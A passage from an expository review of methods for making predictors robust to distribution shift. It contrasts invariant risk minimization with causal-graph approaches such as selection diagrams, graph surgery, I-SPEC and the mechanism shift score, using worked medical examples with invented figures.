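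This argument applies equally to IRM, ICP, ERM and any algorithm that learns causal graphs from the same datasets. A declarative method avoids it only because a person supplies the missing fact, and that person may be wrong about whether protocols can change. Criticizing IRM in particular because developers cannot name the safe environments is therefore too narrow, since no method can derive those environments from training data alone.

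### What IRM could report

The data do contain evidence of the differences among the training hospitals. Regressing the equipment marker on severity gives a slope of 1 in one hospital, 2 in another and 3 in the third. Regressing the orientation marker on severity gives a slope of 1 in all three, and so does regressing severity on X. A developer who knew which variables affect which could conclude that only the equipment mechanism shifted. IRM does not identify this shift. It only tests whether one classifier is optimal in every environment, and it returns a representation and a classifier. No impossibility result prevents a method from reporting more, so on this point Subbaswamy and colleagues have identified a shortcoming of IRM.

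Such a report would also be useful for identifying the mechanisms that did not shift. If developers learned that all the training hospitals used the same orientation rule, they would know that the predictor was untested against a change of protocol. They could then ask the next hospital how it takes its X-rays.

Not knowing which shifts are protected against matters even when the predictor is the same one a declarative method would have chosen. Suppose a user draws the graph and marks only the equipment mechanism as liable to shift. The best stable predictor is again (X + O)/2, but this user can say that it is stable to new equipment and is not guaranteed to be stable to new protocols, which is true in both worlds. A user who also marks the orientation mechanism gets X alone and knows why the training error is twice as high.

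In an example this small, an IRM user could recover much of this information afterwards. The weight on M is zero, and anyone who knows the graph can work out that a prediction from X and O withstands shifts in the mechanisms of X and M but not in those of O or Y. (Without the graph, a weight of zero could also mean that the feature is useless.) A neural network trained on X-ray images has no such list of features. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that a predictor built on a learned representation, unlike one built on recorded variables, does not correspond to anything in the graph. The objection is therefore strongest for images, the kind of data for which Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM.

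*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives another example of why a developer needs to know what varied between environments. It returns to the linear chain in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, and looks for the most accurate predictor whose error is the same in every training environment, which is a different requirement from IRM's. The result is the causal predictor, which uses X₁ alone, if only the noise in X₂ varies between environments, but it is the predictor that uses the effect X₂ alone if only the noise in Y varies.

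Real datasets are finite, so any report of the differences would contain errors. Patel measured how often such errors occur in simulations with ten variables, five environments and a sample size of 2,000. One natural invariance test wrongly rejected the true parents in about half of the runs on linear data, and another rejected them every time, although both were meant to do so only 5% of the time. The test Patel adopted wrongly rejected them in 6% to 9% of runs. But it rejected the set of the parents plus one effect of Y in only 28% of runs, even though the environments disturbed the effects. This does little harm to Patel's procedure, which tests small sets first and stops when it reaches the parents. It would do more harm to a method that chooses the most accurate of the sets that pass, because adding an effect of Y usually improves accuracy.

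### The reply from mixtures of training environments

Defenders of imperative methods can answer that a user can have a guarantee without a list of shifts. Subbaswamy and colleagues grant that such methods can keep the worst-case error low at a new hospital whose data resemble a mixture of the training datasets. If half of the new hospital's patients resemble those at one training hospital and half resemble those at another, the expected error is the average of the errors at those two hospitals, so it cannot exceed the highest error at any training hospital, regardless of which mechanisms differ between hospitals.

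This guarantee is sound, but it holds for every predictor, including one trained by ERM. In the example with two markers, ERM on equal amounts of data from the three hospitals gives weights of about 0.27 on X, 0.27 on O and 0.23 on M. The table compares the mean squared error of this predictor with those of IRM's rule and X alone.

| Hospital | ERM | IRM: (X + O)/2 | X alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, k = 1 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 1 |
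| Training, k = 2 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Training, k = 3 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 1 |
| New equipment, k = 10 | 6.02 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reversed protocol, k = 2 | 1.07 | 3.5 | 1 |

Across all mixtures of the training hospitals, the highest error is 0.43 for ERM and 0.5 for IRM, so someone who cared only about such mixtures would choose ERM. The argument for IRM must therefore concern environments outside the mixtures. Arjovsky and colleagues write that methods that minimize the highest training error cover interpolations between the training environments, while IRM "buys extrapolation powers". In their regression example, with training variances of 10 and 20, minimizing the highest training error works well for variances between those two values, while IRM works well for all variances.

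The table supports this claim for equipment. With k = 10, far outside the training range, IRM's error does not change, while ERM's rises to 6.02. The claim fails for the protocol, where IRM does worse than ERM. Because IRM gave up the equipment marker, it put more weight on the orientation marker (0.5 instead of 0.27), which made it more vulnerable to a change in protocol. IRM can extrapolate only to the kinds of change that occurred among the training hospitals, and it does not identify which kinds those were.

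The reply from mixtures also does not explain how anyone would recognize a suitable hospital. A hospital can describe its scanners, how it positions patients and how it encodes colours, but it cannot tell whether its data resemble a mixture of three datasets it has never seen. To judge that from the hospital's description, the developer would need to know how the training hospitals differed.

Data from the new hospital could settle some cases. Under the reversed protocol, the covariance between X and O changes from 1 to −1, which a developer could detect without knowing any patient's diagnosis. But a developer who must approve a model before knowing where it will be used cannot run this check, and it does not cover a hospital that changes its protocol later.

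### Choosing invariances by choosing the data

Developers can specify invariances indirectly when they use IRM, so the claim that they have no opportunity to specify them is too strong if it includes indirect means. As Lopez-Paz notes, people already choose environments by choosing the training data. In the example, a developer worried about protocols could obtain the desired invariance without drawing a graph, by adding a fourth, synthetic dataset in which O = −Y + noise. The best weights on X and O there are 0.5 and −0.5, so this pair of features no longer passes. Only X alone and the empty set remain, and IRM returns X.

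A developer can also prevent an unwanted invariance. If they expect all future hospitals to have the same mix of equipment as the training hospitals, they could pool the three datasets and label them as one environment. IRM would then have no variation between environments to detect and would keep the equipment marker, as ERM does.

Both techniques require the developer to have thought of the protocol or the equipment beforehand. The developer in effect declares a shift through the data, which gives up IRM's main advantage of finding invariances that nobody had thought of. Both techniques are also less precise than marking a mechanism on a graph, because pooling the hospitals hides every difference between them and a synthetic dataset may alter more than its maker intended. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest a more direct combination, in which a developer adds penalties for chosen invariances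 to IRM's objective and leaves the algorithm to find others.

Lopez-Paz, quoting the philosopher James Woodward, agrees that a claim of invariance is incomplete until it specifies the changes it covers. He also calls IRM "doubly underspecified" in practice, because training supplies only some of the environments and only finitely many examples from each. He differs from Subbaswamy and colleagues on where the specification should come from. He follows another philosopher, Robert Nozick, who held that scientists discover objective facts and the relevant changes together, using each to correct the other. On this view, a list of shifts drawn up before training is provisional, and so is the causal graph it refers to. This is a fair warning to users of declarative methods, but it does not help a hospital that has to decide now whether to use a model.

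Lopez-Paz's proposal to have a language model suggest the environments might partly answer this objection. He intends it for testing the language model's own answers, but the developer of an X-ray classifier could similarly ask which nuisance factors might change the relationship between the image and the diagnosis. A model trained on radiology texts might well mention imaging protocols. Its answer would draw on information outside the three hospitals' datasets, so the argument from identical data would not apply to it. The developer would still have to judge whether the list was complete and whether protocols actually change.

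## The case for declaring the shifts on a causal graph

If a developer already has a list of possible changes from radiologists, hospital records or a language model, they can use a declarative method, which starts from that list instead of searching the data for invariances. Subbaswamy and colleagues favour this approach for safety-critical uses such as medicine, where developers rarely have data from every future hospital and failures can cause serious harm.

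### Marking what may change

In 2011, Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced the selection diagram, a causal graph that declares shifts with extra square nodes called selection variables. An arrow from a selection variable to V means that the mechanism that generates V may differ between environments. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) restates the definition and specifies that a variable without such an arrow has the same mechanism in both environments. Leaving out an arrow is therefore a strong claim, and the guarantee can be false if the claim is wrong. Including an unnecessary arrow may reduce accuracy, because the predictor gives up a reliable relationship.

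In the 2022 framework of Subbaswamy and colleagues, the modeller marks arrows instead of variables. An unstable edge is an arrow whose influence may vary between environments. If the whole mechanism of V may shift, the modeller marks every arrow into V, first adding an artificial parent if V has none. The modeller can also mark a single arrow. For example, frailty might raise the painkiller dose equally in every hospital, while the effect of disease severity on the dose differs between hospitals. Only the arrow from severity to dose is then unstable.

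Neither notation records how large a change may be. A marked mechanism or arrow may change arbitrarily, so a developer who knows that imaging protocols vary only slightly cannot express this.

### Reading stability off the graph

A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. It is active if it carries information between them, which depends on the features the predictor uses. An ordinary variable in the middle of a path lets information through unless the predictor uses it as a feature. But a variable where two arrows meet head to head blocks the path unless it or one of its descendants is a feature. For example, pneumonia and a smudge on the detector can each cause a white patch on an X-ray. The two causes are unrelated, but once a radiologist has seen a white patch, ruling out a smudge makes pneumonia more likely.

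The 2022 criterion uses these rules. If Z is the set of features, P(Y | Z) is stable if

- no active path from Z to Y contains an unstable edge, and
- the mechanism that generates Y is stable.

In the X-ray graph, the arrow from department to style is unstable. Suppose the department is hidden and the features are the style and the image. The path style ← department → pneumonia is active and contains the unstable edge, so the criterion does not certify the prediction as stable, and the prediction is in fact unstable. Dropping the style from the features does not help, because the path image ← style ← department → pneumonia becomes active.

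If the dataset records the department and the predictor uses it, the department blocks both of these paths. The path style → image ← pneumonia is still active, since its arrows meet at the image, which is a feature. But both of its arrows are stable, so the prediction is stable too. This result agrees with the earlier algebra, but deriving it from the graph requires no probabilities.

Read literally, the criterion fails in one kind of case. Suppose smoking causes lung cancer, lung cancer causes a cough, the cough is the only feature, and the smoking rate varies between environments. The only path from cough to cancer is the stable arrow between them, and the mechanism of cancer is also stable. Yet P(cancer | cough) changes because the base rate of cancer changes with the smoking rate. The older test for selection diagrams, which Subbaswamy and colleagues used in 2019, correctly rejects the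 prediction. It requires that there be no active path from any selection variable to Y, and the path from the selection variable through smoking to cancer is active.

### Three ways to remove an unstable edge

Subbaswamy and colleagues sort stable predictors into three kinds, according to how they disable the unstable edges: by conditioning, by intervening or by computing a counterfactual. They compare the three on one graph, to which the following equations add an invented medical story and invented numbers:

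V = noise

U = noise

Y = V + U + noise

D = k × Y + U + noise

R = Y − D + noise

Y is the severity of a disease, and V is a recorded exposure that causes it. D is the patient's dose of painkiller, and R is the pain the patient reports afterwards. U is the patient's unrecorded frailty, which worsens the disease and leads doctors to raise the dose. All variables are measured from their averages, and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. The number k describes how strongly doctors respond to severity. It differs by hospital, so the arrow from Y to D is unstable. The training data come from one hospital where k = 1.

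| Method | Mean squared error at k = 1 (training) | At k = 0 | At k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression on V, D and R | 0.33 | 0.89 | 2.67 |
| Conditioning | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Intervening | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Conditioning means predicting from a subset of the recorded features. Any subset that contains the dose or the reported pain leaves an active path through the unstable edge, so only V can be used. The prediction equals V, and its error is 2 at every hospital. A developer can always estimate such a predictor from ordinary training data. But it ignores reliable information, because pain depends on severity and dose in the same way everywhere.

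Intervening keeps this information. The predictor treats each patient's dose as if someone had assigned it without regard to the patient's condition. This cuts every arrow into D, including the unstable one. The dose is then no evidence of severity in itself, but it still helps to interpret the pain:

P(Y | V, R, do(D)) ∝ P(Y | V) × P(R | D, Y)

The notation do(D) stands for the hypothetical assignment. Both factors on the right are stable, and the developer can estimate both from the training data. In the example, V estimates Y with noise variance 2, and R + D does so with variance 1. Weighting the two in inverse proportion to these variances gives the prediction V/3 + 2(R + D)/3, which has an error of 0.67 for every k.

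Hidden variables can make this second kind of predictor impossible to estimate. If frailty also affected pain directly, the developer could not in general tell from the training data how much of the relationship between dose and pain was due to the dose, and would have to use V instead.

Intervening on the dose also discards stable information, because it cuts the arrow from frailty to dose. A patient who receives a high dose for reasons other than severity is probably frail, and frail patients tend to have worse disease. A counterfactual can keep this information by removing only the unstable arrow, from Y to D. It replaces D with the dose the patient would have received if Y had been 0, which is D − kY, or U + noise. Using this quantity together with V and R + D reduces the error to 0.60.

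This third kind needs much stronger assumptions. The developer has to know the form of the equations as well as the graph, and Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that even experiments cannot verify every counterfactual. In the example, computing D − kY for a new patient would require the new hospital's k and the severity Y, which the predictor is supposed to estimate. The developer therefore could not reach the error of 0.60 in practice. If the modeller had marked the whole mechanism of D as unstable, the counterfactual would have no advantage even in theory, because the link between frailty and dose would then be unreliable too.

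Every stable predictor of the first kind can also be written as one of the second kind, and every one of the second kind as one of the third, the counterfactual kind. So if no stable counterfactual predictor exists, no stable predictor of the other two kinds exists either.

### The graph surgery estimator

In 2019, Subbaswamy and colleagues had already turned the second approach into an algorithm, the graph surgery estimator. It works in five steps:

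1. The developer draws the causal graph, including hidden variables, and adds a selection variable for each mechanism that may vary.
2. The algorithm reduces the graph to the recorded variables, using two-headed arrows to represent hidden common causes. The recorded variables to which selection variables point are called mutable.
3. For every subset of the other features, the algorithm considers predicting Y from that subset while intervening on all the mutable variables. The intervention cuts every selection arrow, so each of these candidates is stable.
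4. An existing procedure, the ID algorithm, determines whether the training distribution is enough to compute each candidate, and gives the formula if it is.
5. The algorithm fits the computable candidates and returns the one with the lowest error on held-out data from the training environment. If there are none, it fails.

In the example of lung cancer, chest pain and aspirin, where the base rate was the only stable prediction from a subset of the features, graph surgery intervenes on aspirin and obtains

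P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

In an invented example, 10% of patients have cancer. Among patients not taking aspirin, 80% of those with cancer and 10% of those without it have chest pain. Among patients taking aspirin, the figures are 50% and 2%. The formula then gives a patient with chest pain a 47% probability of cancer if they are not taking aspirin and 74% if they are. This prediction uses aspirin's effect on pain but not the association between prescriptions and smoking, which depends on the hospital's policy.

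Graph surgery can give a stable prediction even when the mechanism of Y shifts, which no subset of features can do. In that case it also cuts the arrows into Y and drops the base rate, leaving only P(pain | cancer, aspirin). In the example, this raises the first patient's probability from 47% to 89%, because dropping the base rate amounts to assuming that cancer and its absence are equally likely beforehand. The result is stable, but far too high where cancer is rare.

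Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that, if the graph is correct, the algorithm returns only stable predictors and fails only when no stable predictor of this interventional kind exists. It succeeds whenever some subset of features is stable, and in some cases where none is. Its use is limited because it searches every subset, and 20 candidate features already have more than a million.

The simulations meet this assumption because they generate data from the lung cancer graph, with linear equations. Graph surgery used 1,000 training examples from one environment. Ordinary regression and a method that searches the data for an invariant subset of features used 10,000 examples from ten environments. Over 50,000 test environments with different prescribing policies, only graph surgery was consistently stable. The subset search chose all the features in 70% of the runs, although only the empty subset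 was stable. In these simulations, knowing the graph helped more than having nine additional environments, but the comparison does not show what happens when the developer's graph is wrong.

A test on real data addresses this question more directly. Subbaswamy and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, using 17,379 records from two years. They did not know the true graph, so they proposed one in which the mechanisms behind temperature, humidity and wind speed vary by season. In each of eight tests, they trained on three seasons of a year and predicted the fourth. Graph surgery had the lowest error of four methods in three tests, and the highest in two. They observe that it tended to beat ordinary regression where regression did badly, and attribute this to stability. However, in the test where regression had its highest error (47.7), graph surgery had an even higher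 one (54.8). It is unclear from the results whether the graph was wrong or the seasons differed too little for stability to help.

### Bounding the error

Requiring a prediction to be exactly the same in every environment can be too strict. A developer may accept a predictor that varies a little if its error cannot become too high. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) use training data and a selection diagram to compute the highest error that a given predictor could have in a new environment. Their work is part of the study of transportability, which is about when findings from one population carry over to another.

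The method looks for the highest error the predictor could have in the new environment. It considers every set of causal models, one for each training environment and one for the new environment, that reproduces the training data and shares every mechanism the diagram does not mark as different. With unlimited data and a correct diagram, the resulting bound is tight, meaning that some environment allowed by the diagram reaches it. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent each mechanism by a neural network, with the same parameters in every environment that shares the mechanism.

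One of their examples has ten binary causes of Y. A rule that predicts Y from these causes is wrong 20% of the time, because a hidden variable also affects Y. The feature W reveals the hidden variable almost perfectly in the training environments, but W's mechanism may vary. The feature Z is an effect of Y and W, and its mechanism is stable.

| Rule | Error in the two training environments | Error in one new environment |
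|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% and 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes | 20% and 20% | 20% |
| Z alone | 3% and 5% | 4% |

Across the environments that the diagram allows, the first rule's error can reach about 90%, while the error of the rule based on Z never exceeds about 5%. A developer who used only causes of Y would accept four times the necessary error. The diagram justifies using Z, an effect of Y, because it specifies that the mechanism of Z does not change.

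The diagram can also specify, for each mechanism, which training environment the new one matches. In another example, the new environment shares the mechanism of Y with one training environment and the mechanism of the only feature with the other. A classifier with errors of about 11% and 6% in the two training environments can reach 18% in the new one. The guarantee for mixtures of training environments does not cover this case, because combining one mechanism from each environment is different from mixing their data.

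A developer can compute the bound for any predictor, including one trained by IRM. Jalaldoust and colleagues did so on Colored MNIST, marking only the colour mechanism as able to change. The highest possible error was about 95% for ERM and 65% for IRM, both worse than random guessing. They then trained a classifier by repeatedly finding its worst environment, adding data from that environment and retraining. Its bound was about 25%, the best possible because a quarter of the labels are flipped at random. They acknowledge that the comparison is unequal, since their method used information from the causal diagram that ERM and IRM lacked. The result shows how much it can help to specify, correctly, that only the colour mechanism may change.

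### When the graph is wrong or missing

Subbaswamy and colleagues name the reliance on a known graph as the main limitation of their framework. One missing arrow can invalidate a guarantee. Their X-ray graph has no arrow from pneumonia to style, but technicians may well X-ray the sickest patients in bed. Suppose that within each department of the training hospital, they X-ray 60% of patients with pneumonia in bed and 20% of the others (invented figures). A predictor that uses the department, the style and the image will learn that a bedside X-ray triples the odds of pneumonia. At a hospital that X-rays everyone in bed, the style contains no information, yet the predictor still raises a 10% probability of pneumonia to 25%, even though the graph implies that it is stable to any change in style.

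A reversed arrow can do the same. Suppose a developer predicts strokes from blood pressure, and hospitals differ in how many patients they treat with blood pressure medication. If the medication acts on blood pressure and blood pressure causes strokes, then P(stroke | blood pressure) is the same under every treatment policy. If the stroke instead raised the blood pressure, the arrows from medication and stroke meet at blood pressure. Using blood pressure as a feature activates the path between them, so the prediction depends on the policy.

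Training data can expose both errors. The first graph implies that style and pneumonia are unrelated within a department, but the figures show that they are related. In the second case, the developer's graph implies that medication and stroke are associated, while the true graph implies that they are not. But different graphs can imply the same independences, and then observational data cannot show which is correct. If several graphs remain plausible, the developer can look for a predictor that is stable in all of them, or learn part of the graph from the data.

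No test on training data can reveal a mechanism that will shift for the first time at deployment, so leaving a mechanism unmarked is a claim that it will not shift. A diagram drawn before training might well have missed the inverted colours in Mount Sinai's emergency department. The graph itself may also change. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) notes that the standard theory assumes the same variables and the same graph in both environments. If a hospital started to ration scans by age, the graph could gain an arrow that was absent from every earlier environment.

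Graphs are also hard to draw for images and text, and Jalaldoust and colleagues concede that this restricts their approach to a narrow class of problems. The X-ray and Colored MNIST graphs avoid the difficulty by treating the image as a single variable, but someone still has to name the factors behind it, such as style or colour. To condition or intervene on such a factor, the developer also needs recorded values for it or a way to extract them from the image.

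Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, try to make do with a much smaller declaration. They use one simple graph for every problem, in which a hidden factor U affects both the input X and the label Y, and X also affects Y. The prediction then splits into two parts:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(U | X) × P(Y | X, U), summing over the values of U

In their illustration, X is a moral question, Y is a person's answer, and U is that person's values. The first part varies because the kinds of people who answer a given question differ between groups, while the second part stays fixed because how a person with given values answers it is the same everywhere. The training data determine only the sum, which leaves a range of possible predictions for a new group. The algorithm trains a classifier against the worst of these, using features from a pretrained network.

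On Colored MNIST, with the colours reversed in the test environment, this classifier was 76% accurate, compared with about 10% for both ERM and IRM. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim chose its settings using only the training environments, whereas IRM had help from test data in 2019. The results on more realistic images are less impressive. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the method reached 84.6% and ERM 85.5%. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that a change of drawing style on PACS also alters the part of the prediction that their method assumes is fixed. On OfficeHome, a collection of images of everyday objects, the method had the highest average of those compared, 69.3%, and the next best had 68.7%.

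The guarantee also depends on an assumption about the inputs in the new environment, which nobody can check without data from that environment. Because U has no name, the developer cannot tell a hospital whether a new scanner counts as a change in U. The method therefore extends the approach to images but loses much of what made a declaration useful.

Defenders of declaring the shifts can reply that every method rests on assumptions and that theirs can be inspected. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe the set of shifts that the graphical approach protects against as "transparent by design." A radiologist who looks at the X-ray graph can object that technicians treat the sickest patients differently, and the developer can add the arrow and check whether the predictor is still stable. The radiologist would find nothing so specific to dispute in IRM's corresponding assumption, that the training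 environments were diverse enough.

This is a good argument for stating assumptions, but stating them does not make them true. A wrong graph that nobody questions is as dangerous as an unstated assumption, and its formal guarantee may make people less cautious. The benefit depends on whether someone who knows the new hospital reads the graph. For the X-ray graph with the department recorded and the style mechanism marked, the developer could tell that person, "You can use this model even if your departments take and store their X-rays differently from ours, provided that you have the same departments, pneumonia is as common in each of them as in our data, X-ray style depends only on the department, and pneumonia and style affect the image in the same way."

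## The case for discovering the shifts from the datasets

The developer could make that statement to a new hospital because someone had drawn the X-ray graph and marked the style mechanism. Data from several hospitals might have supplied part of this information. IRM requires a record of which environment each example came from, but uses it only to check whether one classifier is optimal in every environment. Other methods use the same record to work out which mechanisms differed, which gives part of the list of shifts that IRM does not provide.

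### The environment label as a variable

These methods treat the environment as one more variable, E, whose value for each patient is the hospital that treated them. In the causal graph, E has an arrow to every variable whose mechanism differs between at least two environments, and no variable has an arrow to E. If the mechanism P(V | parents of V) is the same in every hospital, knowing the hospital does not help predict V once V's parents are known. A variable that still depends on E given its parents is therefore a candidate for a shifted mechanism. In the example with two markers, the equipment marker depends on the hospital even among equally ill patients, while the orientation marker does not, so E has an arrow only to the equipment marker.

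Taking the parents into account matters because a shift in one mechanism also changes the variables downstream. The following invented figures describe three hospitals in a world where smoking causes lung cancer.

| Hospital | Patients who smoke | Cancer among smokers | Cancer among non-smokers | Cancer overall | Smokers among cancer patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 1% | 2.8% | 71% |
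| B | 40% | 10% | 1% | 4.6% | 87% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 1% | 1.8% | 56% |

A and B differ only in the mechanism that generates smoking. Cancer is more common at B because more of its patients smoke, but smokers have the same cancer rate at both places, and so do non-smokers. Someone who believed that cancer causes smoking would instead compare the last two columns and conclude that both mechanisms had shifted. The test therefore depends on having the correct graph, which specifies each variable's parents, and the available methods differ mainly in how they obtain that graph or do without it.

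### I-SPEC step by step

I-SPEC learns the graph from the same data in which it looks for shifts. It has five steps:

1. The developer pools the datasets from all environments and adds E as a column.
2. An algorithm called FCI (fast causal inference) learns a partial causal graph. It connects two variables if they remain associated whichever other variables it takes into account, and then applies logical rules to work out which way the arrows point. Subbaswamy and Saria add the rule that nothing in the data causes E.
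3. The developer reads off the possible children of E. These are the variables whose mechanisms may have shifted between the datasets.
4. The developer decides which mechanisms the predictor should be protected against.
5. For every subset of the features, the algorithm checks whether a prediction from that subset is stable under the chosen shifts. If not, it tries to compute an interventional prediction, as graph surgery does. It returns the stable predictor with the lowest error on held-out data.

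The graph is partial because different causal graphs can imply the same independences. FCI marks the end of a connection with a circle when some of these graphs have an arrowhead there and others don't. I-SPEC accepts a predictor only if it is stable in every graph that the partial graph allows, so uncertainty about the arrows can reduce accuracy but does not invalidate the guarantee.

An error in the partial graph does invalidate it. FCI assumes faithfulness, meaning that two variables are independent in the data only if the graph implies it. If a drug harms patients in one way and helps them equally in another, the effects cancel, and FCI wrongly leaves the drug's effect on the outcome out of the graph. With finite samples, a weak effect can produce the same error.

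Subbaswamy and Saria prove that, under I-SPEC's assumptions, I-SPEC can use any stable subset of features that a search of the datasets can find. It can also make interventional predictions. In their simulation, a hidden cause of Y affects one feature differently in each environment. Their equations imply an expected squared error of 0.26 for the best stable subset and about 0.13 for the interventional predictor.

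### A test in intensive care

Subbaswamy and Saria used I-SPEC to predict which intensive-care patients would die, from data on the first 24 hours of their stay. The 24,787 patients came from three hospitals in one network, with 16,608 at Hospital 1, 5,621 at Hospital 2 and 2,558 at Hospital 3. The 17 real features were age, type of admission, three chronic diseases and 12 physiological variables such as heart rate. To create a harmful shift, they simulated an 18th feature, the time of day when laboratory measurements were taken. Death was associated with morning measurements at Hospital 1 and with night measurements at Hospital 3, but not with measurement time at Hospital 2.

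The learned graph contained 12 possible children of the hospital label, including age, bicarbonate, type of admission and laboratory timing. Ten variables were connected to death, but only age was a cause of it. The other nine shared hidden common causes with death. For bicarbonate, the hidden cause might be an unrecorded kidney condition.

The researchers chose to protect against shifts in only the mechanisms of admission type and laboratory timing, because they thought administrative policy should not affect a patient's predicted risk. They then trained three logistic regressions at Hospital 1. The table shows the median AUC over 100 random data splits.

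| Model | Features used | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 18 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Protected against every detected shift | 7 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Protected against the two chosen shifts | 13 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The unprotected model did worst at Hospital 3, where the link between timing and death was reversed. Protection against the two chosen shifts prevented most of this loss, but the protected model beat the unprotected one by only 0.01 at Hospital 2 and 0.02 at Hospital 3, and was 0.05 worse at Hospital 1. The choice of shifts made a much larger difference, with the model protected against two shifts beating the model protected against everything by 0.10 to 0.14 at each hospital. This supports the complaint that developers who use IRM cannot choose their invariances, although the comparison is indirect because Subbaswamy and Saria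 did not run IRM. They used the fully protected model to imitate the default behaviour of methods that learn invariances from data alone.

They also checked whether models trained at different hospitals ranked patients in the same order of risk. The median rank correlation was 0.82 without protection, 0.86 with two protected shifts and 0.90 with full protection. The lowest correlation between two unprotected models was 0.34.

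The study's main weakness is that the researchers learned the graph from all three hospitals, including the two that served as new sites. The data they used to choose laboratory timing therefore already contained the reversal at Hospital 3. A developer with data from Hospital 1 alone would have had no environment label and would have had to think of laboratory timing unaided. The study shows that choosing among known differences helps, but not that developers can use the method to anticipate a difference at a hospital they have no data from.

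The argument for leaving bicarbonate unprotected so that predictions respond to differences in treatment also has a weakness. A model trained at Hospital 1 does not learn how treatment works elsewhere, so it applies Hospital 1's relationship between bicarbonate and death to every patient. That relationship could be wrong where treatment differs.

### Describing the environments instead of naming them

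A hospital's name is a crude label. If E has an arrow to image style, the developer knows that style differed between hospitals but not whether the scanner or the protocol caused the difference. Joint causal inference, a framework that Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen introduced in 2016, replaces the single label with several context variables that describe how the environments differ. Subbaswamy and Saria regard their own label as the special case with one context variable.

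If scanner manufacturer and imaging protocol are context variables, the learned graph could connect style to only one of them, and the developer could then ask a new hospital about that one. This works only if the two vary separately. If every training hospital with a new scanner also has a new protocol, the data cannot show which of them changed the style. In *iSCAN*, Chen, Bello and colleagues (2023) object that joint causal inference also assumes that the context variables are all connected to one another, which they consider unlikely in practice.

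Another method, causal discovery from heterogeneous data, uses the changes to orient arrows. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) describe its two stages in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*. The method first learns a partial graph from the pooled data and the label, then orients the remaining arrows by assuming that mechanisms change independently of one another. In the correct direction, a change in the cause's distribution carries no information about a change in how the effect arises, whereas in the wrong direction the two changes tend to be related.

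The method also assumes that hidden common causes are constant within each environment, so that the environment label accounts for all of them. A hospital's prescribing policy might satisfy this assumption. The kidney condition in the intensive-care study would violate it, because it varies among patients in the same hospital. FCI allows for such hidden causes, which is one reason I-SPEC often recovers only a partial graph.

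### When few mechanisms shift

Schölkopf and colleagues expected that environments would usually differ in only a few mechanisms. Perry and colleagues call this the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis and use it to find the directions of causal arrows that can't be determined from a single environment's data.

In the table above, the correct graph implies one shift between hospitals A and B, in smoking. The reversed graph implies two, because both the overall cancer rate and the share of smokers among cancer patients change. Between A and C, only the effect of smoking on cancer differs, and the reversed graph again implies two shifts. Perry and colleagues prove for two variables that, assuming faithfulness, if only one of the two mechanisms shifts, both factors change in the reversed factorization, so the correct graph needs fewer shifts.

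For more variables, they define the Mechanism Shift Score:

score of a graph = Σ over variables V and pairs of environments of [1 if P(V | parents of V in that graph) differs between the two, otherwise 0]

No candidate graph scores lower than the true graph. In the example, the true graph scores 1 for A and B, 1 for A and C, and 2 for B and C, a total of 4. The reversed graph scores 2 for each pair, a total of 6. The lowest-scoring graph also gives the list of shifts, which are the terms that count as 1 in its score.

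The hospitals have to be compared in pairs because, in the pooled data from all three, both true mechanisms vary somewhere, so each graph implies two shifts and neither looks better. Perry and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with six variables and perfect tests. With enough environments, the pairwise score identified the entire graph, while the pooled method learned no more than it could have from a single environment. The advantage was smaller when shifts were very rare or very common. I-SPEC also pools its datasets, so extra hospitals could make it harder for FCI to orient the arrows.

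The score requires a test for whether two conditional distributions differ. On nonlinear simulated data, a test designed for linear relationships did noticeably worse than more flexible ones. The theory assumes that each variable has the same parents in every environment and, like causal discovery from heterogeneous data, that no hidden common causes vary within an environment.

Real environments may differ in more than a few mechanisms. In the intensive-care study, 12 variables were possible children of the hospital label. Some of these differences may be too small to matter, because a test on thousands of patients can detect very slight ones. Perry and colleagues suggest their method can still be useful if many mechanisms shift but only a few shifts are large enough to detect.

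Montagna (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*, reaches a similar goal from nearly the opposite assumption. He proves that a base environment and two others are enough to identify the whole graph, however many variables it has, if the noise is Gaussian, no common cause is hidden, and the functions that turn causes into effects are smooth, invertible and the same in every environment. The variance of every variable's noise must also change in both additional environments. Montagna calls the mechanisms invariant, but by "mechanisms" he means only the functions. If a mechanism is P(V | parents of V), noise included, then his theorem requires every mechanism to shift, while Perry and colleagues need most pairs of environments to share some. A developer would therefore need to know roughly how the hospitals differ before choosing between the two methods.

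### Finding shifted variables without the whole graph

A developer who only wants to know which mechanisms shifted may not need every arrow in the causal graph. Chen and colleagues designed iSCAN for this case. One of their motivating examples compares gene regulation in healthy people and cancer patients, where the complete network may be dense but only a few mechanisms differ.

iSCAN starts from variables that have no effects among the recorded ones, which graph theory calls leaves. Suppose L is a leaf generated by

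L = f(parents of L) + Gaussian noise of variance s

L appears in only one factor of the joint distribution. The second derivative of the log joint density with respect to L is −1/s, whatever the values of the variables. For a variable that has effects, the second derivative also contains terms from the mechanisms of those effects, and these terms vary if the functions are nonlinear. A constant second derivative within an environment therefore identifies a leaf.

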